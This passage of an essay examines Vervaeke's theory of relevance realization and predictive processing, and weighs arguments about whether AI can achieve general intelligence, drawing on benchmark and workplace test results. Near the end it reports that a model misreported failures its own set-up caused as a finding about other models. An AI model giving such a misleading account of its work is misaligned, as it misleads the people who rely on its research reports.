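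Andersen's answer is to understand precision in terms of relevance. Someone looking for her keys, he says, gives more weight to cues that identify keys. But to do that she must already know which cues those are. In the Leiden talk, Vervaeke recalled that his heart sank in 2017 when Andy Clark, a philosopher and leading proponent of predictive processing, described precision weighting as task relevance, because task relevance presupposes relevance realization. He credited Miller with showing him that more sophisticated dynamics were involved. Explaining relevance through those dynamics is still hard, because precision leaves relevance out if it means reliability, and the explanation is circular if precision means relevance.

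Reynolds agrees with much of the spirit of the 2022 paper but doubts that relevance is the same thing as precision weighting. He asks whether equating the two explains relevance or is only an assertion. He accepts that the trade-offs limit what an organism can find relevant, but he doesn't see how they produce its options or determine which one it takes. An animal that ought to explore can still go in many directions, and something has to make it switch to exploring. If precision weighting is simply said to do all this, Reynolds thinks it becomes a magic modulator again.

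Reynolds also distinguishes weighing hypotheses from coming up with them. The driver's formula combines two estimates of where the turning is, and no choice of weights would lead her to suspect she is on the wrong road. Reynolds's own example is Sherlock Holmes, who notices a ventilation shaft and thinks of a snake. Predictive processing theorists often treat this creative step as a kind of Bayesian inference, which updates the probabilities of hypotheses in light of evidence. Reynolds replies that they haven't shown this, because Bayesian inference starts from an existing set of hypotheses.

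I find this his best argument, but it counts more against the claim that prediction explains all of cognition than against Vervaeke, who has long maintained that predictive processing needs a theory of relevance.

In *What active inference still can't do*, Parvizi-Wayne (2025) argues more broadly that a new account based on active inference, which purports to solve the problem of relevance, is inadequate as an explanation, as are earlier attempts within the same framework. He doesn't name the accounts in his abstract, so it is unclear from the abstract whether Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke's is one of them. He knew their paper, since he had interviewed Vervaeke about it for the Active Inference Institute. But their proposal adds the trade-offs to predictive processing, and an argument against active inference alone would not refute that addition.

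### Where the weights come from

One reply to the objection is that the brain can learn how much precision to expect. If the driver's visual estimates have typically been off by 1 metre in daylight and 5 metres in fog, the variances are about 1 and 25, so her brain should give her eyesight 25 times as much precision in daylight. *Predictive Coding* (2021) describes how a network can adjust its precisions using the variance of its own errors, which doesn't require anyone to judge what is relevant. The paper also suggests that evolution could have fixed some of the weights.

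The difficulty returns in unfamiliar settings. A driver who meets thick smoke for the first time has to rely on her experience of something else, such as fog, and her brain has to judge whether the two are similar enough. As *Consciousness in active inference* notes, precision itself has to be inferred, and that inference will need precisions of its own.

This chain can end in weights that evolution fixed and in learning rules that the brain follows without interpreting them. In the interview, Vervaeke objects that evolution can respond only to lasting conditions, whereas relevance changes in a moment. Your left big toe, for example, becomes relevant as soon as somebody mentions it. But a fixed rule can have changing results. An inherited tendency to attend to whatever a speaker has just named would explain the toe example.

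Learned reliability still doesn't explain why anything matters. Vervaeke's answer is that relevance starts from the needs of a living body, a view Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) support in *The Problem of Meaning*. A bacterium swims towards chemicals it can feed on and away from harmful ones without searching a store of facts to find out that food is important. Precision could help turn such needs into behaviour. If an animal's brain gives high precision to signals of hunger, and its expectation of being well fed is hard to revise, the animal can reduce the prediction error only by eating.

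Kiverstein and colleagues use the free energy principle, Karl Friston's proposal that organisms act to keep themselves in the states they expect to be in. They don't think its mathematics alone can explain why organisms have needs, because it can also describe a pair of swinging pendulums, which don't need anything. In their view, the needs have to come from biology.

The most complete reply combines these ideas and adds planning. Needs and past experience supply the priors, errors show where the world departs from them, and precision determines how much each error counts. The organism then compares the outcomes it expects from different actions. A cue could count as relevant, on this account, if it would change which action looks best. This handles the earlier examples well, because the smell of smoke would change what the person in the room does, and the number of books wouldn't. But she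 can't test every cue against every plan to find out which would change her choice, and Dennett's second robot was still attempting a similar search when the bomb went off.

I think these replies can end the regress, but they move the combinatorial explosion into planning. Something still has to limit the cues and actions that the organism considers, and existing models offer little help with this. Reynolds says that Kiverstein and colleagues themselves accept that most versions of active inference start from a search space specified in advance. Precision weighting may then be a good way to choose among the options, but the designer has already narrowed them down, which is the task the frame problem concerns.

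Ending the regress this way would also be a problem for Vervaeke, because the regress is one of his main reasons for thinking that no algorithm could realize relevance. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Djedovic, Vervaeke and colleagues say that an algorithm could at most mimic the process. On their view, a program that computed precision weights would only imitate relevance realization, however well it performed.

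## Relevance realization as a test for artificial general intelligence

Vervaeke once thought that a program could do more than imitate relevance realization. In a 2013 book about SmartData, a proposed kind of software agent that would look after people's personal data, he and Ferraro argued that virtual agents could realize relevance by running the mechanism the two had described. In 2024, Johannes Jaeger, Anna Riedl, Alex Djedovic, Vervaeke and Denis Walsh argued in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that no algorithm can capture the process completely.

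In the later paper, Jaeger, Djedovic and colleagues also criticize Vervaeke's own earlier work. They say that his economic account and the formal versions of predictive processing both treat relevance as the product of a simple repeated algorithm and take the agent's goals for granted. They want to ground these accounts in biology, not discard them. Even so, someone testing an AI system on the 2013 view would check whether it runs the right mechanism and copes with ill-defined problems, while someone following the 2024 view would first ask whether it is alive.

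### The argument from small worlds

The 2024 argument rests on a distinction that the paper credits to the statistician Leonard Savage. A small world is a setting whose possibilities are all specified beforehand, like a game of chess. In a large world they are not. The argument has four premises:

1. Organisms live in a large world, where nobody could list in advance all the features that might matter to them.
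2. Algorithms live in small worlds by definition, because a programmer has to supply the terms in which they work, explicitly or implicitly.
3. A problem has to be well defined before any heuristic can apply to it. An algorithm that defined it would need a search space of its own, and so on without end.
4. Things are relevant to an agent only in light of its goals, and only living things have goals of their own.

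Jaeger and colleagues conclude that relevance realization is not an algorithmic process and that the problem of relevance never arises for algorithms. They say the hope of building purely algorithmic systems that think and act like people is a "pipe dream".

They support the fourth premise by arguing that living things make themselves. A cell uses enzymes to make the parts it needs, including more enzymes, and it dies if this cycle stops. This gives even a bacterium its own goal of staying alive. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't build its own parts. On this view, a program has nothing at stake and runs only because someone starts it.

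Jaeger and colleagues think that any program that imitates relevance realization will leave something out, and they compare this with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The comparison is weak support for their argument, because Gödel's theorem limits what a given system can prove but doesn't show that people or bacteria escape similar limits. An incomplete model can also do the same job as the process it models. A chess program doesn't capture everything about how a grandmaster thinks, but it can beat the grandmaster. If AGI means competence as broad as a human being's, a program wouldn't have to imitate relevance realization completely to qualify.

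Jaeger and colleagues also rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that no algorithm could fully capture a system whose parts all produce one another. His claim is disputed, and in 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart published a computable expression of this mutual production.

### Do trained models live in small worlds?

The second premise matters most for current AI. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces, but the human eye also has a fixed set of receptor types, and they don't determine in advance what a person can see. A vocabulary of 100,000 pieces allows 10^50 strings of ten pieces, and no programmer has marked what matters in each. During training, the model adjusts its internal numbers to predict text better, and so picks up patterns that its designers never listed. When it runs, a component called attention weights each earlier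 piece of text according to the context, so the same word can count for a lot in one conversation and almost nothing in another.

Jaeger and colleagues give unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, one sentence in the main text of their paper. They say that the framing still comes from outside, though indirectly and implicitly. In one sense they are right, since people choose the data, the design and the training objective. But "implicitly" makes the premise very hard to test. If whatever a trained system does counts as implicitly programmed, no performance could show that it had left its small world. Evolution also shaped a bacterium's responses to food and toxins before the bacterium existed, yet they count those responses as relevance realization.

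The small-world premise also poorly describes systems that act through tools. GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in 2026, can do research online, install software and troubleshoot problems that it sees on a screen. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. A web page or an error message may contain something that neither the designers nor the user foresaw, and the model has to work out whether it matters. The premise is a better description of the logic programs that first ran into the frame problem, or of a thermostat, which responds to the outside world but only to its temperature.

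The fourth premise holds up better. People chose Astra's training objective and give it tasks, and it doesn't build or repair the hardware it runs on, so there may well be nothing that is relevant *to* Astra. That doesn't mean Astra can't pick out what is relevant to somebody else. A vet can work out what matters for a sick horse without sharing the horse's interests. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the vet's judgment grew out of her own needs. They would then have to show that such judgment can't come from any other source, such as the written judgments of millions of people.

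Their account is also hard to reconcile with the claim that relevance realization is general intelligence. They write that a bacterium avoiding toxins and finding food is "no less realizing relevance" than a person deciding whether to explore or exploit, and that the two differ only in complexity. On this account, a test for relevance realization would pass every bacterium but fail a program that could do every human job. Such a test might reasonably show whether something acts on its own behalf, but it wouldn't measure how much the thing can do. A test for AGI would have to measure the difference in complexity, which the paper leaves vague.

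### What Vervaeke grants language models

Vervaeke's lectures present a more favorable view of AI than the 2024 paper. According to the summary published with the lecture *What AI Can Never Be*, Vervaeke (2025) grants that large language models such as ChatGPT show forms of generalized intelligence. In his view, they lack embodiment, caring and participatory knowing.

Vervaeke divides knowledge into four kinds. Propositional knowing is knowing that something is so, and procedural knowing is knowing how to do something. Perspectival knowing is knowing what a situation is like from one's own point of view. Participatory knowing, such as a parent's knowledge of a child, comes from taking part in something that also changes the knower. Language models plainly have a great deal of propositional knowledge, or at least something that serves the same function. Now that they operate software, it is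 hard to deny that they have some procedural knowledge too.

In the lecture, Vervaeke also distinguishes intelligence from rationality, reasonableness and wisdom. He sees caring about how one cares as the core of rationality, and connects it with correcting one's own biases and self-deception. A system could therefore be as broadly intelligent as a person, which is what many people mean by AGI, and still not be rational in Vervaeke's sense.

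His concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. If language models have some general intelligence, and general intelligence is relevance realization, then language models realize relevance to some degree. But the 2024 paper says that algorithms never encounter the problem of relevance. Vervaeke could drop the claim that general intelligence is relevance realization, or he could say that the models borrow their sense of relevance from the people who wrote their training text. Borrowing is plausible because people mostly write down what they think is worth mentioning, so their text records what mattered to them. But children also learn much of what matters from other people, and they go on to make their own judgments.

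It is hard to tell which of the gaps Vervaeke considers permanent. The lecture's title says "never", but its summary attributes the gaps to the current paradigm of AI. The summary also says that people who want wise machines must first become wiser themselves, which suggests that such machines are possible. In the forum thread *The principles of intelligence and cognition*, a viewer of an earlier talk similarly reported that prediction alone is very far from AGI, but that Vervaeke agrees AGI is attainable.

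The 2024 paper makes the stronger claim, ending with the statement that "no machine will ever understand" what makes life meaningful. However, it defines machines as physical implementations of algorithms. An artificial thing that made and maintained its own parts would fall outside this definition and might count as alive. A robot that only recharged its own battery would not qualify, because it wouldn't be building itself.

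The most consistent reading is that Vervaeke thinks no program, however large, could fully realize relevance, but an artificial organism might. On this reading, AI systems so far lack embodiment and caring, and it would take a different kind of system to have them.

### Theorems, games and office work

AI systems have now proved theorems that had long been open. According to the launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics and scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems.

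Proving a theorem is a well-defined problem, since the goal and the permitted steps are clear and a computer can check the proof. But it can be far beyond exhaustive search, like the chessboard with the missing corners, and the solver may have to find a new way of looking at it. A system that succeeds where specialists failed for decades has dealt with a combinatorial explosion, which is a large part of what relevance realization is supposed to explain. The proofs are therefore real evidence of the ability in a restricted setting, though they don't show that the system could have decided which theorems were worth proving.

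ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case for the small-world argument. It consists of unfamiliar interactive environments that a player has to learn about by exploring. Astra scored 99.9%, and Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that it beat the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of the levels. Each environment is a small world to the people who designed it, but not to a player who hasn't yet found out what matters there. The player can still assume that a solution exists, which is often not true outside a game. MindStudio, a software company, reports that the ARC Prize team cautioned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence, but Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported the view from inside OpenAI that AGI had arrived.

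Results differ for ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones.

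Astra made one of its mistakes while running a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, which limits how much text they can produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. Astra had noticed the missing answers but misjudged why they mattered.

Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests they are weak at the self-correction that Vervaeke expects of a rational agent. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.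 The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the benchmarks largely fail to measure whatever separates them on this work.

These results fit Vervaeke's expectation that AI will do worse where nobody has defined the problem in advance, but they don't show that lacking a living body is the cause. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to cover work that is easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them, which could produce the same pattern. The tasks also came from one employer, and a capable newcomer might misjudge what Epoch's staff consider important.

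The best average rose from 65% in October to 82% in November. If the two rounds are comparable, the weakness is shrinking without anyone giving the models a metabolism. Even its disappearance would not refute the 2024 argument, which allows for imitation and sets no limit on how good the imitation can be. For the same reason, the argument is of very little use for predicting what AI systems will be able to do.

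### A system designed from the theory

In *Realize What Matters*, Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington used the theory as a guide to build R3CON, a program that helps a language model answer questions about document collections too large for it to take in at once. They took from Vervaeke's work the principles that relevance depends on the task and changes as the reader learns more.

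They illustrate the second principle with Bram Stoker's novel *Dracula*, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. They ask how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel, and the captain's log ends with his plan to tie his hands to the wheel. Neither document alone establishes that the captain died, so a reader who summarizes each one separately may leave out the detail that connects them.

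R3CON first has the language model summarize what each document contributes to the task. In a second round, the model rereads each original document alongside the first-round summaries of all the others:

new summary of document k = summary of (document k, given the task and the previous summaries of every document except k)

The program withholds the document's earlier summary so that the model interprets the document from scratch. The model then designs a structure for the information, such as a table of victims and causes of death, and fills it from the originals. Finally, it writes code to search that structure and answers the question. On the *Dracula* question, R3CON found all 13 victims, and none of the nine rival methods did.

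Theologitis and colleagues also tested R3CON on two sets of questions about real documents. CorpusQA covers education, finance and real estate, and Loong covers academic papers, financial reports and legal cases.

| Method | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|
| R3CON | 70.64% | 37.43% |
| Best of the nine rival methods | 50.76% | 29.01% |
| R3CON without relevance extraction | 52.58% | 23.96% |
| R3CON without structuring | 63.22% | 32.97% |

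Removing the relevance summaries lowered scores by 18.06 points on CorpusQA and 13.47 on Loong, much more than removing the structure did. The overall gains are large compared with the statistical uncertainty, but uneven. On legal cases, R3CON beat the best rival by only 0.03 points.

The results show that extracting what matters for a task before reasoning about it helps. They are weaker evidence for Vervaeke's theory. Accuracy was about the same with one round of summaries as with two, so rereading, the part most distinctive of the theory, added little. The rest of the method is mostly task-focused summarization, which researchers were already studying in 2005. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored 70% on CorpusQA with a stronger model and without any of R3CON's preparation, although it cost $1,625 to run, compared with $439 for R3CON.

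R3CON also leaves the hardest part of the problem, identifying what is relevant in each document, to the language model. Its design doesn't explain how the model does this. The user supplies the task, so the system never has to select a question worth pursuing. No part of R3CON corresponds to opponent processing, so the experiments don't test the trade-offs that Vervaeke proposes as the mechanism of relevance realization. Researchers could test them by adding two coupled processes, one that shortens the summaries and one that restores detail, and checking whether the changing balance between them works better than the best fixed summary length.
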